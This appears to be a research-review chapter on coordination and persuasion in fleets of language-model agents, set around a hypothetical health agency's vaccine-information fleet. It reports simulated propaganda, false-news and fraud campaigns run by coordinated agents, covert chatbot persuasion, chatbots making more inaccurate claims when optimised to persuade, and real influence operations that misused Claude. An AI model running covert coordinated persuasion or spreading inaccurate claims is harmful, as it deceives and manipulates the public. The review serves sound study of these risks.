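The result of one step did not predict the result of many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Change can also be uneven. In a 50-agent chain described in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), stories passed unchanged through several agents and then changed in a burst. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

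### Conventions nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how agents come to agree without a leader. Baronchelli cited this work to support the claim about malicious swarms. In each round of their game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games and was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a larger population.

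Populations of 24 agents settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

The agents came to favour some letters over others even when no single agent did at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first game, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56.3 per cent of the time by the third. The preference came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. As more agents chose M, others met it more often and had more success with it.

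This is a problem for the earlier recommendation to question a few fresh copies to learn about the rest, because a fresh copy has an empty memory and would show no bias here. The agency could instead give single copies prepared memories, as Ashery and colleagues did to find the cause, or let small groups interact and observe the outcome.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. In laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. With the language models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their letter without any such agents.

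A committed agent in a real fleet could be one whose notes still contain an old rule, or one that an outsider has tampered with. The agency cannot conclude that 2 per cent, or 100 agents, would be enough to convert its fleet, because the threshold may depend on the size of the population as well as on the model. Agents that can consult official guidance also have a reason to resist a false claim about asthma, which the agents in the game lacked because the letters were arbitrary and they scored points only for matching. They have less reason to resist where the guidance leaves a gap, such as whether "pressure no one" permits reminders. There, a fleet whose agents talk to each other might settle on a rule that nobody at the agency chose.

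### Agreement without negotiation

Copies of one model may not need to negotiate to coordinate. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid with as many goals. Each goal could go to only one robot, and a separate copy of the same model controlled each robot's choices. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. When robots wanted the same goal, each copy named the robot that should have it, without seeing the others' answers. The prompt stated that the others were identical models.

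Seven models produced 8,511 conflicts. Five agreed on the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of them, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed in 99.0 per cent. The two Llama models agreed in 70.7 and 60.6 per cent. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they answered at random, so the weakest result is not much better than chance.

A fixed rule, such as always giving way to the robot with the lowest number, would produce agreement every time. Sinishaw and colleagues found that robots finished sooner on average with each of the seven models than with that rule, because the models took distances into account.

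However, a model that agreed often could still plan badly. Qwen2.5-VL agreed in 95.9 per cent of conflicts but ranked the goals so badly that it created 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as either Gemma model. Its robots took longer as a result.

The experiment shows a benefit of uniformity. If three of the agency's agents see the same public question, they could probably agree, without exchanging messages, on which one should answer. The same tendency would lead them to agree on a wrong answer about asthma. The agency can rely on such agreement when any shared choice will do, but it needs an outside check for facts.

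### When an orchestrator corrects errors

An orchestrator reduces errors when it has information the agents lack or checks their claims against a source they did not write. It spreads errors when it accepts a claim because many agents repeat it. Its own mistakes also spread, because its instructions reach every agent.

An orchestrator reduces the total harm from errors like the asthma claim only if it stops more than 95 per cent of them. If the agents are independent, one agent's error lasts about 250 days before staff happen to read it, and misinforms about 200 people. If an orchestrator sends the claim to the whole fleet, staff will see it in about 20 of the replies they read that day, but even if they correct it by the next morning, 4,000 people will have heard it.

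The agency can meet that requirement much more easily by introducing new claims gradually. Suppose the orchestrator first sends any new factual claim to 50 agents. They will answer about 40 questions on asthma in a day, and staff can read all 40 replies. If the claim is false, it will reach about 40 people instead of 4,000. That is also fewer than the 200 whom a single independent agent would misinform, so the orchestrator reduces the total harm even if it stops no false claims itself. However, a correct answer to a new rumour will reach most of the public a day later.

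The agency should also have the orchestrator record where each claim first came from, so that thirty reports that go back to one caller count only once. If thirty agents independently hear the same complaint about a pharmacy, that is good evidence that something is wrong there.

But it may be a mistake to spend the whole budget on the orchestrator. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. Those orchestrators combined a few agents' findings on one task, so the result may not hold for an orchestrator that rewrites 5,000 agents' instructions.

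### Persuasion has no answer key

In almost all of these experiments, a program can check the answers, such as whether a name is right, two letters match or a robot reaches its goal. Being able to check answers also seems to affect how well agents coordinate. In Kim and colleagues' study, groups whose members checked one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where the answers were mostly numbers. In open-ended web browsing, where agents could verify less of what they told each other, an orchestrator improved results by only 0.2 per cent.

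Agents can check only some parts of a persuasive message. An orchestrator can compare a statement about asthma with the guidance, but it cannot look up whether a worried parent will find the statement reassuring. If it asks the other agents, it learns only what their shared model predicts. A group could therefore converge on a style that all its members rate highly but parents dislike. Only evidence from people, such as follow-up calls, can correct that.

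The experiments are also much smaller than the agency's fleet. The largest population has 200 agents, and most groups have fewer than ten. None of them has members of the public constantly bringing in new claims. Such claims could start many false rumours at once, but they could also break up a false consensus.

The agency could measure how quickly its agents copy one another before any error occurs. It could have a few agents say "jab" and the rest say "injection", then count how many agents use each word every day. Both words are equally correct. If "jab" spreads to hundreds of agents within a week, a false claim could probably spread the same way.

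## Simulated influence campaigns

The groups of agents described so far worked on tasks or talked to one another, and had no public to persuade. Other researchers have put campaign agents on a simulated social network whose ordinary users are also language models. This lets the researchers vary how the campaign agents coordinate and count how often the users respond.

These simulations are better evidence of how fleets behave than of how the public responds to them. Real fleets also consist of language models, so simulated fleets closely resemble them, but nobody knows how well simulated users represent people.

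### Ten campaign agents among forty users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how coordination affects coherence and reach. The test used an imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, and half of these leaned toward the campaign's side. In each of 50 rounds, the agents read a feed and could then post, comment, re-share or follow.

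In the first condition, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In the second, each agent's prompt also named its nine teammates. In the third, the agents also met privately every five rounds to review their results, and each made three recommendations. An orchestrator ranked the five best and sent them to all the agents. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition. The similarity scores have a maximum of 1.

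| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Similarity of what agents re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Campaign re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |
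| Audience diversity score | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 | – |

A preprint of the study, by Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), used three runs per condition. It put the similarity of posts at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, so the gain from planning looked smaller. Most figures changed between the two versions, but those for ordinary users' re-shares and comments and for audience diversity are identical, so they may still come from the original three runs.

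### What coordination changed

The campaign agents' posts were already very similar when the agents knew only the goal. The shared model cannot be the main reason, because the ordinary users used it too and their posts were much less alike. The shared instructions probably matter more, since all ten campaign agents promoted the same candidate and hashtag, while the ordinary users had 40 different profiles and opposing politics. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary users who support the same candidate.

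Very similar messages can also contradict each other, as the two sentences about vaccines in pregnancy showed. Praise for a candidate contains fewer checkable facts than the health agency's advice, so ten agents have fewer chances to contradict each other here than 5,000 would on vaccines.

The campaign agents did not know which accounts were their teammates, yet 83 per cent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. For each agent, 9 of the 49 other accounts belonged to the campaign, so random choice would have given about 18 per cent. Presumably the agents looked for posts that promoted their candidate, and teammates had written most of those.

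Coordination also raised engagement. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post 59 per cent more often when the agents planned together than when they knew only the goal. About three fifths of that gain appeared once the agents knew their teammates, so Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates is nearly as effective as planning together. However, according to the preprint's appendix, the prompt that names the teammates also contains explicit instructions for coordination, while the main text says the agents received no such guidelines. Part of the effect may therefore come from telling the agents to cooperate.

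Much of the activity around the campaign's posts probably came from the campaign itself. Under joint planning, the average post started a cascade of 4.37 posts, counting the original, all re-shares and all comments. Ordinary users directly contributed only about 1.5 of the roughly 3.4 responses. The agents seem to have treated engagement from one another as a sign of success. One said it wanted to re-share a post "because it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

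The audience did not become more varied, at least by the study's measure. For each campaign agent, the researchers counted the responses from each ordinary user and calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone responds equally often and approaches 1 if all the responses come from one user. The diversity score is 1 minus that coefficient, so it measures only how evenly users respond. An agent that got one response from each of the 20 supporters would score the same as one that got one response from each of ten supporters and ten opponents, although the second agent reached more kinds of people under the definition of reach used here.

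Coordination also made the campaign easier to spot. When the campaign agents knew only the goal, their re-shares overlapped about two and a half times as much as those of ordinary users, and when they planned together, more than three times as much. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports the researchers' view that platforms should look at how accounts behave together, because such patterns remain even if each post looks genuine. Being easier to spot is a drawback only for an operator who hides, though the health agency's agents would also waste effort if they mainly re-shared each other.

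### Does coherence cost reach?

In the simulation, posts' similarity and their re-shares rose together. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between coherence and reach, but the simulation had little chance of revealing one.

In every condition, the agents were free to choose their own words and tactics. The conditions differed only in what the agents knew about one another and whether they planned. The study therefore tests coordination among agents with this freedom. Testing delegation would also require agents that had to post fixed messages.

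The campaign also had little room to reach more people, because almost everyone could see it whatever its agents did. Users could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round in a network of only 50 accounts, and half of these came at random from accounts they did not follow. On a real platform, people see a tiny fraction of what others post, so reaching a new audience is much harder.

The audience was also simple, as its members differed mainly in whether they were supporters or opponents. In the worked example on delegation, adapting messages helps less when audiences differ less. The preprint reports that more than 80 per cent of the supporters who adopted the hashtag did so after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, while opponents needed many more. The campaign thus did best with people who already agreed with it, though a user may also adopt a hashtag to argue with it.

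Fifty rounds may be too few for the agents' notes to make them diverge, and ten agents are a small fleet. The researchers also ran a simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigning, for 300 rounds, and Ballon reports consistent results. However, *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that collective behaviour changes nonlinearly with group size. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a separate test in which Llama 3 70B, an earlier relative of the model used here, could reach agreement without a leader only in groups of up to about 30 agents. A fleet of 5,000 agents may therefore not behave like one of ten or 100.

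### A leader who assigns the work

In an earlier simulation, central control did make the agents less effective. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, placed 100 agents that spread false news among 900 ordinary users. In the centralised version, a leader followed the group's progress and told the others what to do. In the decentralised version, the agents had no leader but could recognise one another's posts and decide whether to support them. Over ten runs of each, the leaderless group collected more likes and re-shares from ordinary users. The same happened in a second simulation, where the agents tried to sell fraudulent products.

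Ren and colleagues report that agents under a leader behaved more and more alike, while leaderless agents tried a wider range of approaches. This need not conflict with the result of Orlando and colleagues, because the central agents in the two studies did different jobs. Ren's leader assigned tasks, whereas Orlando's orchestrator collected proposals from the agents and returned the most popular ones. Ren's leaderless agents also resembled Orlando's agents that knew their teammates. Both studies are consistent with the idea that agents gain most from seeing what the others do, and that central orders can reduce this gain.

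But the leader may simply have directed the agents poorly. It ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and Orlando and colleagues found that models of similar size struggled to produce sensible campaign posts. It also had few agents to direct, since on average only two of the 100 were active at any time. A more capable leader might have told the agents to try different things. The study counted engagement and did not measure whether the leaderless group reached more kinds of people.

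### More voices or more exposure

Coordinated campaigns usually get their messages seen more often, so it is hard to tell whether coordination itself persuades. Usman and Williamson (2026) separated the effect of coordination from that of exposure in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. In each trial, 12 simulated users discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds, while either one campaign account or four pushed the same side. From the second round on, every user saw exactly one campaign post per round, so there were 60 exposures per trial in both cases.

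The researchers fixed their design and main comparison before looking at the results, and completed 448 trials, including controls. On a scale from −3 to +3, four sources moved users' opinions 0.057 points further than one source did in the main set of models (95 per cent interval −0.009 to 0.125). In larger versions of three of those models, four sources did slightly worse than one. So the simulation is not good evidence that several voices persuade better than one when people see them equally often. The extra re-shares in Orlando's simulation may matter only because they led users to see the campaign more often.

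In the same experiment, users who saw a feed of one another's posts, ranked by likes, also used more similar words than users who saw only the topic. The effect was small, but it appeared in both sets of models. An operator who wants ten different voices may therefore have to limit how much the agents see of one another.

Orlando and colleagues call their smallest differences in similarity highly significant, but they compared every pair of posts, and posts from the same run influence one another. Usman and Williamson compared whole trials instead. By that stricter standard, Orlando's study has ten observations per condition, and a rise in similarity from 0.86 to 0.87 is very weak evidence of a real difference.

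### IO Factory

The largest of these simulations is in *IO Factory*, by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote the *Science* article on AI swarms. It covers a whole campaign in ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. Campaign agents post publicly, while a manager that never posts receives summaries and sends the agents private guidance. Ordinary users read, react and write their own posts.

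The system's main strength is that it logs who posted what, which users saw it, how a model evaluated the post, and whether the user's opinion changed as a result. A researcher can therefore trace any change in average opinion back to individual posts. In most real campaigns, outsiders see only the posts, and the operator sees little of how they affect people's opinions.

However, a formula produces the changes of opinion. Each user has a value from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a user sees a post, the value moves by

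Δ = *p* τ *u* *r* λ *d* γ.

Here *p* is how persuasive a judge model finds the post, γ is the judge's confidence, and *d* is the direction of the post. τ is the user's trust in the post's source, *u* is the user's sensitivity, and *r* shrinks when the user sees the same post again. λ is the general speed of change, which the researchers set. If *p* is 0.6, τ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the others are 1, the value rises by 0.027. If the researchers set λ to 0.2 instead, the value rises by 0.054 for the same post and user.

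The main tests used 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign agents. For each of 13 runs with a campaign, the researchers made a matching run without one and subtracted any change that also occurred there. One campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, which means that the simulator produces them reliably under these settings, but Olejnik and colleagues say they are not estimates of how far real people would move.

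The campaign on institutions had the larger effect because a higher proportion of its exposures changed the user's value. The simulator evaluated about 60 exposures per user in that campaign, and 90 per cent of them changed the value. In the other campaign, it evaluated about 50 per user for each attitude, and only about 30 per cent did so. Reach was a poor guide to effect even in the simulator, since the same share of users, 49 per cent, had some interaction with a campaign account in both campaigns.

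The same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the posts, played the users, ran the manager and judged how persuasive each post was. A bias toward a certain style would therefore affect both the posts and their scores.

The IO Factory experiments also do not yet show how much control an operator should keep, because every campaign had a manager. The run with 100,000 ordinary users and 10,000 campaign agents shows only that the software works at that size. But the system is well suited to studying the question, because researchers could repeat the same campaign without the manager, or with the manager guiding only some of the agents. They could then use the records to see whether any difference in results came from the messages or from how many users saw them.

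### How far to trust a simulated public

When a language model plays a member of the public, its default opinions affect its responses. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested this in 4,400 runs with four models and 55 policy statements. With a single persuader, simulated users generally moved toward the persuader's position. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, the users ended up much closer to the opinion the model gives when asked without any context. The health agency will usually face people who argue against vaccination. If the model it uses to simulate the public already favours vaccination, the simulated users may move toward the agency's view even if its agents argue badly.

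The study also measured opinions privately, by asking each user to choose among seven answers and recording the probability of each answer. Users rarely mentioned in their posts that their opinion had shifted, so counting re-shares and hashtags, as Orlando and colleagues did, can miss changes of opinion even among simulated users.

Small technical choices can affect a simulation's results as much as the campaign does. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving two of Orlando's co-authors, changed how the agents' profiles were written but kept the content the same. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time with one version of the profile and 23 per cent with another. On a simulated social network, rewriting bullet points as prose hardly affected whether GPT-5.2's agents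 posted, replied or re-shared, but they picked the same target in only 55 per cent of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the change had almost no effect on how strongly the network sorted itself by opinion.

This matters for Orlando's results, which depend heavily on whose posts the agents re-shared. The main experiment used one model, and the paper does not report what happens if the profiles are written differently. Ye and colleagues add that a result that stays the same under all such changes may still be wrong about people.

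Too few studies check their simulations against people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for offering a few realistic-looking transcripts as proof and reporting little about how results vary between runs. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) found 4,200 search results on such simulations for the first three months of 2026, and argues that the field is growing too fast for its standards to keep up. Some researchers have begun to make the comparison. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated comments with what the real users did, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how models and people change their minds after reading the same arguments. The latter's subtitle indicates that the two diverge.

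The health agency could still use a simulation to narrow down its options. It could separately vary how much of each message the brief fixes and whether the agents see one another's replies. It should run the simulated public on a different model from the one its agents use, write the profiles in several ways and include a rival campaign. If one design does best in every version, it is worth testing with real people. If the best design changes with the formatting of the profiles, such as whether they use bullet points, the agency has learned nothing about the public, though it may have learned how well its agents keep to the facts.

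## Persuasion experiments: what wider reach is worth

The health agency cannot learn from simulated users how much its agents would persuade real people, or whether messages tailored to each person would persuade them more than one good message for everybody. Experiments on people are better evidence, but most of them pay participants to talk with a chatbot, so they measure the effect of a conversation but not how often people would have one without being paid.

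### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added to that effect.

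| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

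The persuasive gain from conversation is a reason to delegate to autonomous agents, because a fixed script cannot hold a conversation. However, part of the gain may come from length, since a conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message.

Length and speed seem to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid elite competitive debaters to argue against the same kind of opponent as the AI, with time to research the issues and cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent that posts short public replies may therefore persuade much less than the same agent in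 a private chat.

### Tailoring

Information about the person had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about AI that targets individuals. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model each person's initial rating and reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and having a second model choose replies to suit the person. No method added more than one point. This suggests that knowing about someone in advance adds little. It doesn't show the same for adapting during a conversation, because every chatbot could respond to what people wrote, with or without this information. The health agency's agents need the freedom to answer each person, but they probably don't need information about that person beforehand.

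Other experiments give mixed results on tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles did better than generic ones, and other work in which tailoring added little to a well-written generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar split. One possible reason is that tailoring adds more to a weak generic message than to a strong one. In a 2023 experiment that Velez and colleagues cite, generic and targeted messages both changed opinions on one policy, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy.

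*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies. If a correct guess about a person adds 0.43 points and a wrong one subtracts a full point, an agent would have to guess right at least 70 per cent of the time for tailoring to be worthwhile.

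### Persuasion and accuracy

Factual claims persuade people, but chatbots that made more of them also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, however, only 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

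A chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, 6.5 more than the average chatbot. It would also make an estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A person would therefore read about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

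The inaccuracy may be a by-product and not the reason these chatbots persuade. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The agency could restrict its agents to claims in the official guidance. They would then have fewer claims to make, so they would probably persuade somewhat less, but they would also have fewer opportunities to contradict one another.

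### Candidates in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the effects on people who initially opposed the candidate:

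| Election | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | over 2,300 | 3.9 toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 |

The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most voters already had firm opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the shift again reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbot discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Opinions on a new vaccine may be about as easy to change as opinions on the ballot measure, unless the vaccine becomes a partisan issue.

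After a month, about a third of the American effect remained, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the British one. These effects are fairly durable for a single conversation, but the agency would still lose more than half of its effect if people waited a month to get vaccinated.

In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to be factual. If a party's fleet runs on such a model, all its agents could therefore be more prone to error than its opponents' agents.

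### From opinions to actions

The agency wants people to get vaccinated, and agreeing with it is only a step toward that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 14,779 people in the UK, in which a chatbot asked them to sign a real petition. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in the other.

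The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. In the second trial, using information about the issue to argue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. An agency that must not pressure anyone, and so limits itself to information, might therefore give up about a third of the possible effect on signing. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and on signing, but eight strategies are too few to rule out a substantial one.

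Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The agency's agents would therefore have to answer the doubts of undecided people and tell willing people where and when they can get vaccinated. An agent can usually find out which of these a person needs by asking. However, signing a petition takes a minute and is painless, so the figures may not apply to vaccination.

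The evidence on charity fundraising is more direct. In the trials against human experts, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Both had to persuade by text, though, and canvassers may do better in person.

### One voice or several

A fleet can also repeat a message or deliver it through several agents. Most of the evidence on repetition is older than language models. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them in earlier sessions, a result that researchers have replicated many times. Repeating a whole argument, however, seems to help only up to a point. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty found in 1979 that students agreed more with a message after hearing it three times than after hearing it once, but agreed less after five.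 The turning point varies, and in a 2015 meta-analysis of advertising experiments, Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend put it at about ten exposures.

Agreement among several sources persuades partly because it looks like independent confirmation. In experiments that Stephen Harkins and Petty published in 1987, the same arguments persuaded people more when they came from several speakers than from one, but not if the listeners believed the speakers had formed their views together. This finding seems to have few direct replications.

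*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with AI. Its 94 participants discussed two social issues with one, three or five agents, which presented the same content in each case. Three agents moved opinions further than one. Five moved them no further than three, and more participants rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position. With only about 30 people per group, the difference between three and five agents may be due to chance. Earlier studies of virtual agents conflict. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one in which adding one-sided persuaders alienated people and persuaded fewer of them, and another in which several agents could do better than one.

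Even if several voices do help, the health agency should not make its agents look independent, because they are all copies of one model. A covert operator may gain from hiding that its agents are connected, but would lose that gain if people noticed the connection.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people in a group chat with three agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two agreed, and in a third, the two that agreed changed sides partway through. On factual questions, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, though these participants presumably also read more arguments against their view. Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and held their own opinion more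 firmly. When agents changed sides without explanation, some participants became more confident, but others suspected that someone was directing the agents.

The health agency should worry most about agents on the same side contradicting each other about a fact, which did not happen in either experiment. Lee and Lee's results suggest that an unexplained difference causes more suspicion than an explained one. If one agent sends people to a pharmacy and another sends them to a family doctor, each should mention that the rules depend on the region, so that people who compare the answers can see why they differ.

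### People who can scroll past

Experiments with paid participants skip the hardest step for most campaigns, which is getting people to receive the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. To measure how many would, they ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

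Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, and video advertising $100. The comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that a chatbot is as persuasive outside a survey as in one, while an advertisement retains only 1 per cent of its effect, the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they asked. At the experts' median of 14 per cent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

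In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked, at least ten times a week. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

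Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. Forty per cent of the covert group never received the message, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and later added prompts about the economy.

But missed messages explain only part of this tenfold gap. Among people who received the message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages contained much less about the policy, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Many people had also read them weeks before the final survey, whereas people in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards.

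Participants who were likely to hear the message more often heard it 2.4 times as often as the others, but their opinions moved no further. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase persuasion, because these participants also differed in what they talked about, and the average effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

Even with these restrained messages, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it.

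The agency has a different problem, which is finding people who would not write to its agents. Those who do write have already raised the subject themselves. Paid participants are a poor guide to people who would not write, because paid participants have agreed to give a conversation their attention and nothing else competes for it. Chen and colleagues found that their paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

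### Reach, engagement and effect

The total change in opinion is

people reached × share who engage × average change among those who engage.

Suppose the agency's advertisements reach a million people and 1 per cent of those people start a conversation. If every agent makes the same case, a conversation moves people by 8 points. Tailoring the case to each person adds another 0.43 points, but the agents may then contradict one another. Assume that people who notice a contradiction, perhaps because a neighbour received different advice, do not change their opinion.

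| Design | Share who engage | Average change | Total change (points × people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 8.00 | 80,000 |
| Tailored, nobody notices a contradiction | 1% | 8.43 | 84,300 |
| Tailored, 10% notice one | 1% | 7.59 | 75,900 |
| Tailored, 10% notice one, more people engage | 1.2% | 7.59 | 91,000 |

If engagement is the same, tailoring does worse than the uniform message when more than 5.1 per cent of people notice a contradiction. The threshold falls to 3.5 per cent if noticing one moves people 4 points away from the agency's position. A small gain in persuasion therefore justifies very little loss of coherence.

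A small gain in engagement justifies a much higher risk of contradiction. If tailoring raises the share of people who start a conversation from 1 to 1.2 per cent, it remains better than not tailoring until about 21 per cent of people notice a contradiction. So the case for giving agents more freedom depends mainly on whether that freedom gets more people to talk to them.

By the same calculation, a fixed text can have a larger total effect than a conversation. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and a short text by 7, the conversation has the larger total effect only if it reaches more than 70 per cent as many people as the text. That may be difficult, because reading 200 words takes about a minute, while the conversations in the British experiment took nine.

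The agency could measure this by randomly assigning regions to uniform or tailored messages and surveying everyone it tried to reach, including those who never replied to the messages. It should calculate a separate total for each group it cares about, because a single total ignores differences within the audience.

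## Automated campaigns observed in the world

Outsiders can study covert campaigns only through what somebody has discovered and published, unlike experiments, in which researchers decide who receives which message. Most disclosures come from companies that sell language models, social media platforms, and journalists with government sources. Model companies see what an operator asks for but usually not how the public responds, while platforms see the accounts and their posts but not the instructions behind them.

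Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic chose these cases for being notable or new rather than typical. In most of them, people decided on the message and used the model to produce it in bulk.

### Seventy news sites, one account

Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the network's material.

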